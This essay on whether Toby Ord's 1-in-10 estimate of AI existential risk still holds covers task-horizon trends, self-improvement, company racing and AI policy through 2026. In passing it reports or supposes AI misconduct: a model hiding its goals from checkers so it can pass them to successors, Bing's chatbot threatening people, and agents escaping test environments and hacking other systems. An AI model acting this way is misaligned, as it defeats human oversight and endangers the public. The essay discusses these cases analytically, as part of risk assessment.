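The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had so few very long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks really take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimated horizon of 40 hours could then be anything from 17 to 92 hours. The author could not rule out that METR used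 more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would bias the trend itself.

The same proportional increase in task length also does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of METR's trend less impressive, but it does not weaken the recent part, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

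The trend is weaker evidence about Ord's claim for two further reasons. In February he had said he would not be surprised if horizons kept rising partly because companies were spending more on inference. METR's measure would hardly reflect that cost. In July he observed that even if the trend continued perfectly, nobody knew what length of task would correspond to AGI.

### AI that improves AI

AI could cross the human range much faster if it took over the work of building better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, Wiblin asked Ord whether this would cause an "intelligence explosion", a massive leap in AI abilities. Ord said no, then explained that he thought it unlikely but credible. He called the possibility one of the biggest issues in AI, although his median date for transformative AI was as late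 as 2038.

He was doubtful mainly because AI research involves much more than programming. Researchers also have to decide what to try when nobody knows what would work, and he saw little evidence that AI could do this. Even instant programming might not bring AGI much closer. He thought an explosion would be "quite plausible" if AI could replace human researchers completely, but progress might still flatten out as it approached some limit.

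METR's results on judgment tasks support the first part of this argument. The new mathematics weakens it somewhat, since AI answered questions that experts had been unable to answer, though each question was already clear. Some evidence also suggests that help with the simpler work already makes a difference. According to a heavily redacted METR study from November, mentioned by Newsroom America, AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

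In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine so far beyond human ability that it could design a better machine, which would then design a better one still. Around 2000, Yudkowsky suggested that the process could start with a much less capable program, one good only at improving its own code. By the day after it was started, the program might have rewritten itself a thousand times and become superintelligent. Its makers would have to give it the right values before starting it, when it could not even understand English.

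Today's version is more gradual. Thousands of researchers at companies work alongside AI systems, which do a growing share of the work. People can watch what happens, look inside the models with interpretability tools, and stop if something goes wrong. Ord thinks this is somewhat safer than the old picture, in which much of the danger came from having only one attempt.

He examined the mathematics of an explosion in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Economists often model self-improvement with an equation in which A is the AI's ability, k is a constant and r measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress:

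dA/dt = kA^r

If r is 1, ability grows exponentially. If r is even slightly greater than 1, ability in the equation becomes infinite by a definite date. Nobody expects that to happen literally, but the equation may describe a period of extremely rapid growth before some limit slows it.

Ord argues that such models neglect the time each cycle of improvement takes. Suppose the first AI takes 12 months to build its successor, and each later system takes half as long as the one before. The times (12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on) add up to 24 months, so there would be infinitely many generations within two years. But if training and testing a new system always takes at least three months, there would be only four generations in that time. Growth could still be faster than exponential, because each generation might bring a larger improvement, but ability could not become infinite by any fixed date.

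This makes the most extreme outcome less likely but doesn't rule out a dangerous one. Ord's colleague Tom Davidson thinks the most likely result is roughly five years of AI progress within one year, followed by a plateau. Whether people could cope with those five years of progress would depend on how capable AI already was when they began. Ord said that if the previous five years of progress had happened in one, it would have been very disruptive but still somewhat manageable.

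He described four ways self-improvement could make things worse. One is that it might speed up AI's abilities more than it speeds up safety research or government, leaving people less prepared at every level of AI ability. METR's tests give some reason to expect this, because the models were much better at coding than at designing evaluations.

A single misaligned system could also corrupt all its successors. If GPT-7 secretly had its own goals and did most of the work of building GPT-8, it would have a reason to pass those goals on. This could happen even if self-improvement did not speed up progress. GPT-7 would have to hide its intentions from the people and tools checking its work, which is harder while models still reason in readable English.

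Faster progress could also cost society the chance to learn from smaller accidents. People had slow cars before fast ones, and muskets before machine guns. If five years of progress took one year, companies might release a model in 2027 that would otherwise have appeared in about 2032, and nobody would have seen the models in between. A slowdown near human level would give society more chance to learn, because people would see more of those intermediate models.

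The last danger concerns competition. At a steady pace, a company a year behind the leader stays a year behind. But if the leader makes five years of progress in one year, its rival falls about five years behind by the old standard and may never catch up. Companies that believe this have a reason to race now, whether or not self-improvement turns out to work.

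## The cost of compute, corporate competition and government action

In 2024, Ord was already worried about racing between AI developers, and he attributed much of it to the cost of compute. Language models need so much compute that, as Ord put it, "running an AGI lab is no longer possible as a nonprofit", or even as a rich company's side project. Labs that had been fairly academic and cautious came to rely on much larger companies for compute. In return, those companies wanted products quickly and more control over the labs' work.

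In 2019, the competitors in AI were a few small research labs. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the cost of computing later brought in Microsoft, Google, Amazon and others, and that AI began to affect their profits. He thought these companies understood the risks of advanced AI less well than the labs did. He feared they would push the labs into riskier releases, resist helpful regulation, and make it much harder to stop if a system looked too dangerous.

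### Who pays for the compute

Spending on compute has kept growing. In November 2026, the news agency Xinhua reported that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, took in $115.8 billion in a single quarter, twice as much as a year earlier. About 93% of this, roughly $108 billion, came from data centres. Much of this hardware runs finished models for customers rather than training new ones, but a leading laboratory needs hardware for both.

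None of the leading American laboratories now runs its AI business as a non-profit. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and xAI has been part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. OpenAI started as a non-profit, but in October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a form of company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. Microsoft received about 27% of it and OpenAI's non-profit foundation 26%. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. By September 2026 it had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

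A profitable laboratory depends less on any one partner, so this part of Ord's account is somewhat out of date. The commercial pressure remains, because customers and shareholders also want better products soon.

### The Bing episode

Ord's main example of this pressure was Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023. In the talk, he explained it largely in business terms. Microsoft had invested early in OpenAI, which gave it what might have been the largest lead in AI it would ever have. It used that lead to compete with Google in search, Google's main source of income. The chatbot was powerful but "badly misaligned". It threatened journalists and even threatened to kill a researcher in AI ethics.

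Microsoft got the threats under control and had what Ord considered a real challenge to Google. Google then merged its two AI laboratories, Brain and DeepMind, and had the combined laboratory focus on building ever larger language models and putting them into products immediately.

The episode can be read more hopefully, since the threats came to nothing, everyone could see the fault, and Microsoft mostly corrected it. That is roughly how Garfinkel expected AI development to go. But the failure did not make either company more patient. Google had just watched a rival release a product too early, and it responded by speeding up its own releases.

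### Why companies race when they would rather not

Companies can end up racing even if all of them would prefer to be careful. Suppose two equally advanced companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each can either test its next system carefully or rush it out. If both make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one rushes, it gets $90 billion and the other gets $10 billion. Each company that rushes adds two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which each company would count as a $1 trillion loss. Each decision to rush therefore costs each company $20 billion on average.

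| | The other company is careful | The other company rushes |
|---|---|---|
| This company is careful | $50 billion | −$10 billion |
| This company rushes | $70 billion | $10 billion |

A company is $20 billion better off if it rushes, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and end up with $10 billion each, though they could have had $50 billion each if neither had rushed.

The result depends on how seriously the companies take the danger. A company would be careful whatever its rival did if it counted a catastrophe as a loss of more than $2 trillion, and would always rush if it thought rushing added almost no risk. This is why it mattered to Ord that the new competitors seemed to understand the risks less well. The example also explains how a company can race while asking for a law against racing, since a rule that forced both to be careful would leave each company $40 billion better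 off.

Many people in the industry say they are in this position. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. In the letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, which they said the world lacked, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included senior figures such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

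### Whether expensive hardware makes AI easier to govern

A reader who commented on the transcript of Ord's talk thought he had overlooked an advantage of expensive hardware. Chips cost a lot and governments can in theory track them, so in the reader's view AI's dependence on them slows its development and makes it easier to govern. No government could supervise AI that anyone could train on a laptop, but a large data centre is much harder to hide.

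The United States and the European Union have both acted on this fact. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs of more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

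But the commenter's point has held up only in part. Export controls last only as long as governments want them. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Rules based on training compute also don't account for the abilities a developer gains by running a finished model for longer. Running a finished model also takes far less hardware than training it. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and modify until few safeguards remain.

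Governments have used their control over the chip supply much more to hold back a rival country than to set a pace for their own companies. Nearly four years after the first export controls, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* still saw no technical means of controlling the pace of the whole industry. Chip tracking could become one, but somebody would have to build the system and give it legal force.

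### What governments had done by February 2024

Ord regarded government action as the good news. He saw the chip controls of 2022, introduced a month before ChatGPT came out, as the first sign of serious intent. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, said they were deeply worried about what they had helped to create. Later that month, they and many other experts signed a short statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, soon issued a similar warning.

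That autumn, Biden signed his executive order on the safety of the most advanced systems. Britain held an international summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI. Britain and the United States each founded a national AI safety institute. Ord called this "an amazing shift in the Overton window", the range of ideas that people in politics treat as respectable. The shift had taken only 16 months, and Ord thought it lowered the risk.

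These measures have had mixed fortunes since then.

| What Ord counted in 2024 | What happened next |
|---|---|
| US controls on chip exports | Trump loosened them for the H200 in December 2025 |
| US executive order on AI safety | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Bletchley summit | Further summits followed, but the AI Safety Summit of 2023 had become the AI Impact Summit by 2026 |
| British and US safety institutes | Both governments dropped "safety" from the names in 2025; Britain's is now the AI Security Institute |

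### American policy since 2025

When Trump revoked Biden's order, the duty to report large training runs ended. In June 2026 he signed an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Companies can refuse, and the government has no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In August an official told CBS News that the detailed framework was ready, but would not describe its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

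*美发布新版人工智能行政令* (王, 2026), an article in a Chinese defence newspaper, reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, some people in the industry wanted only 14, and the White House settled on 30. If this is right, it is an example of the corporate resistance that Ord feared, though a rival country's military press is not the best source on White House negotiations.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that they accepted:

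- The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, during training as well as after release.
- A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. In the example of the two companies, such a promise helps only if each expects the other to keep it. The outside auditors could make each company somewhat more confident that the other will, but a company that broke its word would risk little more than embarrassment.

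Some US states have gone further. California requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy. As of July, the proposal had not become law.

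### Europe and Britain

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, The Next Web reported that month. The largest fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly within weeks. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

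These cases could show how far the law reaches. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the experiments in which the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents happened. If they are right, the Commission can police the models that companies sell but not these experiments, even though a system capable of taking over might do so before its developer released it.

Britain is trying to restart international negotiations. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, the disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. The compact is still only a proposal, and the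 many countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI did not bind themselves to much.

### The companies ask for limits

Ord had expected the large companies to fight regulation, but in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for some. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said two things had changed his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which he said had shown agents working together with fanatical devotion towards a goal nobody had given them. He feared that a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet's machinery within 6 to 12 months.

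In 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. By 2026, he believed even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and independent evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block training or releases, and companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. That delay alone would limit self-improvement to four to six generations a year. It is close to the kind of minimum cycle time that Ord thought would keep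 an intelligence explosion from running away.

Amodei still opposes stopping altogether. He says a halt is not feasible, would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Under their proposal, companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

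Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb the cost of audits, but the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. Karpf, objecting to the September essay, doubted that the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race.

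Both objections are partly right. Compliance costs do favour large companies, and a general slowdown could help the leader stay ahead. A law that applied only above a certain amount of training compute would exempt most of the businesses Sacks had in mind, but it would also exempt small models that people modify for dangerous purposes. Karpf's point is a good reason for governments to write the rules and choose the inspectors themselves, which is closer to what Amodei asked for in November than to the voluntary accord.

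Congress has not acted so far. In September, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Congress nor Trump was in a hurry to act. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after the first essay. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) compared lawmakers to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree.

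### Whether companies can still stop

Ord also feared that competition would keep laboratories from pulling "the emergency brake". In 2026, two of them did pause or delay some work, though only briefly. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to its November report *Managing frontier AI risk*. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by six weeks and postponed some releases, according to VandeHei and Allen.

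These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic version of Ord's fear, since both companies stopped expensive work in the middle of a race. But they gave up little compared with what a serious problem might require. If the length of task that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 30% in six weeks, which a company could probably make up. Nobody knows whether a company would stop for a year while its competitors carried on. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believe that their strongest internal models are already too dangerous to release.

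### Is racing still bad, and governance still good?

Ord said in the talk that the racing was bad and the improved governance was good. The best argument against his view of racing is what Amodei calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Something similar may have happened with outside scrutiny. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in early September, and before the end of the month six companies had accepted outside audits, a weaker form of the same idea.

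Competition can therefore spread good habits, at least when they are visible and fairly inexpensive. It is much less likely to give anyone more time, because a company that falls a year behind will lose customers whatever its recruits think of it. Amodei admits that leading the field also speeds it up, and says of pacing rules that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". So racing is still bad, and it has probably become more dangerous since 2024, because AI now helps to build its successors and therefore advances further in each month of racing.

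The second half of Ord's summary needs more qualification, because some of what he counted as governance is also part of a race between countries. Export controls may slow China down and give the United States more time to be careful, but they also encourage both governments to treat AI as a contest, which gives each a reason not to restrain its own companies. There has also been some cooperation. In September 2026, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

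The EU can now punish AI developers, whereas the United States, where the leading laboratories are, has replaced a compulsory reporting rule with requests and promises. American politicians pay far more attention to AI than they did when Ord wrote his book, but they have gained little authority over the companies. Voluntary reviews and audits are probably no more than the response Ord already assumed in his 1 in 10 estimate, so they give little reason to lower it. The EU's powers, or a law like the one Amodei proposes, could give a better reason if they covered the training and testing of new systems.

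## Why Ord left the figure unchanged, and what his later timelines imply

Ord ended the AI part of his 2024 talk by judging each change. He said the shift to language models had had "quite mixed effects", the racing was bad and the improved governance was good. He called the overall picture mixed and gave no new number, though he knew his audience was hoping for one. He explained that he had rounded his 2020 estimates, "usually to the nearest factor of 10", and that none of them had moved that far.

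Rounding explains why Ord's estimate for AI stayed at 1 in 10. He also did not say whether the risk had risen or fallen, because he could not tell whether the good changes outweighed the bad ones. The same was true for pandemics. By contrast, he said that the climate risk had fallen and the nuclear risk had risen, even though his estimates for both stayed at 1 in 1,000.

### What he has said since the talk

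In a 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked Ord whether his 1 in 10 estimate had gone up or down. "I'm not sure," Ord said, adding that the direction had been easier to see for many of the other risks. He counted the lucky features of language models as good news and the race between companies as bad news, and said there was now evidence that the companies would cut corners to win. He thought the biggest effects on safety had come from "somewhat random aspects" of the technology. If so, the next chance development could just as easily make things worse.

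By November 2025, Ord thought reinforcement learning had partly undone the good luck about agents. On the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, the host reminded him that he had called AI the most speculative major risk in the book. Ord replied that it was less speculative now, partly because the heads of the leading companies had signed a statement about extinction. He still thought AI might stall because it lacked some ingredient of intelligence, or might turn out to be fairly easy to align. He rated AI the greatest risk of this decade but would not guess which risk would be greatest in 70 years.

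He also described four dangers in that conversation: an AI system could seize power, a person could use AI to seize power, a terrorist could use it to make a biological weapon, or people could gradually lose their wealth and influence to AI systems that outcompete them. He didn't know which was the most dangerous, and noted that some remedies for one make another worse. A new estimate covering all four would not be comparable with the 2020 figure for "unaligned AI", which seems to be mainly about loss of control.

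Ord gave no new estimate in his most recent long interview either. Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) came out on 6 August but was recorded on 2 July, before the mathematical proofs of the autumn and before the companies asked for a slower pace. The only probability of disaster Ord used was a hypothetical 1 in 100. He told 80,000 Hours that even someone 99% sure of a safe outcome should count 80 million expected deaths, which is 1% of the world's population and more than died in the Second World War. He then recalled a set of principles that he, Hassabis, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all signed, one of which is that people should put effort into AI's risks in proportion to the expected harm. That argument works at 1% as well as at 10%, which may be one reason he has not revised his number.

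### Which factor each change affects

In the talk, Ord did not restate either factor of his original calculation, 0.5 × 0.2. He discussed how quickly AI was improving but did not say whether he still gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a century.

The table below shows where each change would enter the calculation. Ord gave verdicts only on language models, racing and governance as a whole. The finer directions and the last column are inferences from his reasons.

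| Change Ord described in 2024 | Effect on the risk | Factor affected |
|---|---|---|
| Language models are not agents by default | Lower | Conditional risk |
| Language models learn about human values from text | Lower | Conditional risk |
| Training on human text brings rapid progress | Higher | Chance of AGI, and conditional risk if people have less time to prepare |
| Progress may stop or slow near human level | Lower | Both |
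| Laboratories depend on large companies for compute | Higher | Conditional risk |
| The largest technology companies race each other | Higher | Both, since AGI comes sooner and with less care |
| Governments control chips and begin to regulate | Lower | Mainly conditional risk, but also the chance of AGI if the rules hold it back |
| Experts and politicians take the danger seriously | Lower | Mainly conditional risk |

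Most of the changes affect the conditional risk, and some raise it while others lower it, so Ord's uncertainty about that factor is easy to understand. Forecasts bearing on the chance of AGI, however, moved toward earlier dates. In the survey of AI researchers that Ord had relied on in 2020, the date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved from about 2060 to 2047 by the time of the talk. Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, reproduces an 80,000 Hours graph of predictions from the forecasting website Metaculus, where the average forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. The essay also cites Helen Toner's observation that "long timelines" once meant no sign of AGI in the next 30 years, whereas many people who hold them now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20.

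Someone who had raised the first factor from 50% to 80% would have to lower the conditional risk from 20% to 12.5% to keep the estimate at 1 in 10. Ord may have believed in 2024 that language models had made AI that much safer, but he did not say so.

### Changing a risk and learning about it

In the talk, Ord distinguished between changing a risk and finding out that it had always been higher or lower than people thought. His example was climate change. People had made the worst outcomes less likely by cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been. Climate scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much the world warms if carbon dioxide doubles. The likely range had been 1.5 to 4.5°C for about 40 years, and became 2.5 to 4°C. This meant that the most extreme warming had always been less likely than the old range implied.

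Ord did not sort the AI changes in this way, but most of them are easy to place. Governments changed the risk when they restricted chip exports and founded safety institutes. The advantages of language models were mainly a discovery, since researchers found that learning from human writing was the easiest route to general ability. Racing was a bit of both, because it adds to the danger and is also evidence of how companies behave under pressure, which a well-informed forecaster might have predicted in 2019.

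If people make AI safer, Ord's original estimate of 1 in 10 may still have been right when he wrote it, but if they discover that AI was always likely to be safer than he thought, the estimate was too high from the start.

Ord's remarks on pandemics in the talk also matter for AI. In the book, he had argued that a clear and present danger would unite humanity. Covid-19 did unite people for a few months, but then the response split along the usual national and political lines. Biosecurity experts had expected governments to overspend on preparations for a while and then lose interest, but Ord said "we didn't even see a panic stage". His 1 in 10 had assumed that people would respond strongly as the danger from AI became clearer. If Covid is a fair guide, he had been too optimistic about that response, and the conditional risk was above 20% all along.

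In July 2026, Ord drew a more hopeful lesson from the same pandemic. He had followed the early case numbers and cancelled his American book tour, but only about two weeks later anyone could see that the tour was impossible. He expects governments to notice the danger from AI in much the same way, provided it grows gradually enough for them to see. Both lessons may be right, because people can recognise a danger quickly and still fail to keep cooperating, and controlling AI would probably take years of cooperation.

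### Ord's forecast for transformative AI

Ord has not updated his 1 in 10 estimate, but he has published a detailed forecast that bears on the first factor. In *Broad Timelines*, he argues that nobody has enough evidence to predict the arrival of advanced AI to within a few years, and that people should spread their expectations over a wide range of dates.

One of his reasons is that well-informed experts have disagreed for years. Holding a narrow forecast means dismissing most of them, even though in a disagreement between equals the other side has the better view half the time. His other reason is that the experts' own forecasts are much wider than the single dates people quote. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is well known for expecting powerful AI soon. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median date for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work was 2030,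 but he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years.

Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because most plans for making AI go well have to work before the world reaches it. Wiblin quotes him calling it "the deadline for alignment".

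| Transformative AI arrives | Ord's probability in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Within 3 years (by 2029) | 10% |
| Within 5 years (by 2031) | About 20% |
| By 2038 | 50% |
| Within 100 years (by 2126) | 90% |

The first and last rows come from his 80% interval, which runs from 3 to 100 years. He gives a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives before the interval begins and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century or never comes. In his forecast, the cumulative probability rises by about four percentage points a year up to 2038, then by less than half a point a year on average over the remaining 88 years.

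The 90% is approximate. In July, Ord first recalled the interval as roughly two years to more than 100, then settled on 3 to 100. But the forecast is clearly far above the one in two he used in 2020, and it covers nearly the same period as his original table, which runs to about 2120.

The 90% also allows for people deciding not to build such systems. Ord wants to predict when the systems will actually exist. He dislikes forecasts of when AI *could* arrive if nothing stopped it, because a forecaster can always blame a missed date on a pause or a treaty. In the interview, he said that a global moratorium was credible enough by itself to give at least a 10% chance that transformative AI does not arrive by 2040.

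### What the forecast implies for the 1 in 10

If transformative AI takes the place of AGI in the original calculation and the conditional risk stays at 20%, the result is:

0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

The risk over the century would be 18%, nearly twice Ord's published estimate. To keep the total at 10%, the conditional risk would have to be:

0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.11

That is a fall of almost half. Ord has not made this calculation or endorsed either answer.

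The timing of the risk matters as much as its total. With an even chance of transformative AI by 2038 and a conditional risk of 20%, the risk from systems that arrive by then is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Ord multiplied the same two numbers in 2020, but for systems arriving within 100 years rather than about 12. For systems that arrive within five years, the risk is 4%.

The calculation is reliable only to the extent that the two definitions match. In 2020, AGI meant AI that outperforms humans at almost every task. Transformative AI could arrive before AGI, because a system with extraordinary skill at hacking, persuasion and research might be able to take over the world and speed up science while still being unable to run a café. Transformative AI could also arrive after AGI, if the first AGI were so expensive that nobody could run enough copies to double the rate of progress.

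Ord compares AGI to a cloud that hikers can see from the foot of a mountain. It is useful to plan for, but once the mist thickens around them, they can't agree on when they entered it. In February 2026, *Nature* published an article arguing that the best current models already count as AGI. Ord's own standard for AGI is somewhat higher, but he accepts that the question is debatable. If the article were right, the first factor would already be 100%, and the second would be the risk from something much weaker than he had in mind in 2020.

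The exact threshold makes little difference to the chance of arrival within a century. Ord's forecast adds so little probability per year after 2038 that a definition met ten years later would lower the 90% chance of arrival by perhaps four points, and the overall risk from 18% to about 17%. The threshold matters more for the conditional risk. Transformative AI is defined as able to take over if it is misaligned, which excludes an AI that surpasses people at most tasks but cannot gain power. For that reason alone, the conditional risk should be somewhat higher than 20%.

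A single conditional risk for the whole century is also a simplification. Ord thinks people are least prepared for transformative AI if it comes soon. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the conditional risk is 20% for an arrival within five years, 12% for one between then and 2038, and 6% for one later in the century. Then:

(0.2 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.12) + (0.4 × 0.06) = 0.10

With these figures, the total is still 1 in 10, and AI that arrives soon is as dangerous as Ord thought in 2020. But anyone who defends the old estimate this way has to believe that extra years before AI arrives greatly reduce the risk.

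Ord gives some reasons to think they would. He considers an agreement between the United States and China not to build superintelligence quite credible in the long run, because the danger will be easier to see and both governments will want to survive it. He also thinks far too little attention has gone to how each country could check the other's compliance. In the Cold War, the superpowers could prove they had destroyed bombers by sawing them in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see the pieces. Ord suggests that the two countries could each bring a million AI chips to Geneva, test the other's, and destroy them all or hand them to an international body. More time would also help researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, who is looking for a kind of AI with stronger safety guarantees.

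But Ord's list of what might change by 2035 includes bad news. Export controls could have given China 13 years to build a better chip industry. China could have invaded Taiwan, which makes most of the West's advanced chips. People who warn about AI could have lost their influence because nothing terrible had happened yet. A long wait probably lowers the conditional risk, but it is hard to be confident that the risk would fall by more than two-thirds, as in the example.

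Events since the talk also make a general fall to 11% hard to support. Many companies have built agents, racing has become more dangerous, and American rules remain mostly voluntary. Models know far more about human values than they did in 2019, and many can reason in readable English. These are substantial improvements, but they would have to outweigh everything else to cut the conditional risk nearly in half. Ord's own numbers therefore fit a rise better than no change, although 18% is too precise an estimate.

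### How much rounding can hide

An estimate of 18% would not necessarily have changed Ord's published number. Rounding to the nearest factor of 10 means choosing from 1 in 1, 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the halfway point between two values is the square root of their product:

√(0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 0.032

√(0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.316

Anything from about 3% to 32% therefore rounds to 1 in 10. An estimate of exactly 10% could triple without appearing to change.

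However, Ord said "usually", and some estimates in his table are more precise than this. He gave 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 50 for other human-caused risks. If he would also have used 1 in 3 for AI, then only values from about 5.8% to 18.3% round to 1 in 10, and 18% is just inside that range.

The total in the table's bottom row would be harder to leave unchanged, because it would make plain a change that readers could miss in the AI row alone. If the AI risk rises to 18% while the other risks stay the same and are independent, the total goes from about 18% to about 25%, or from Ord's 1 in 6 to 1 in 4.

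Rounding this heavily is reasonable when there is so little data, since a change from 10% to 11% would mean nothing. But it makes the estimate a poor way to track changes over a few years. A government could halve the risk, or a race between companies could double it, and the estimate would still be 1 in 10. Over a period as short as the one between the book and the talk, it is more informative to say whether the risk has gone up or down, and Ord felt unable to say that for AI.

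### Whether a stall in scaling would lower the risk

Ord expects growth in the compute behind AI to slow at around 2030, for several reasons. Much of the recent growth came from companies spending more money, and from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC switching production from other chips, such as those for phones, to AI chips. Neither can continue indefinitely. Once all of TSMC's production goes to AI, further growth would require new factories, and building ten times as many would take a long time. Good training text is also limited, because the books published in 2026 add very little to those already published.

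If scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by 2030 or 2035, Ord would take this as a hint that something else is needed, perhaps an idea as original as the neural network, which imitates the connected cells of a brain instead of following rules of logic. He guesses that the field has such an idea about once a decade.

It is tempting to conclude that a stall would make the century safer, but this depends on what happens afterwards. Consider a simple model with invented numbers. There is a 50% chance that current methods lead to transformative AI within the century, a 40% chance that other methods do, and a 10% chance that nothing does. Let r₁ be the conditional risk if current methods succeed and r₂ the conditional risk if other methods do. The total risk is:

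0.5r₁ + 0.4r₂

Now suppose scaling stalls, and the chance of success by current methods falls from 50% to 10%. Some of the lost 40 points will go to other methods, because researchers who would have been beaten to the goal still have the rest of the century to reach it. If s is the share that other methods recover, the new total is:

0.1r₁ + (0.4 + 0.4s)r₂

The stall lowers the total only if r₁ is greater than s × r₂. The table shows this comparison for three pairs of conditional risks.

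| Conditional risks | Total before the stall | Other methods recover nothing | They recover 80% | They recover everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: both 20% | 18% | 10% | 16.4% | 18% |
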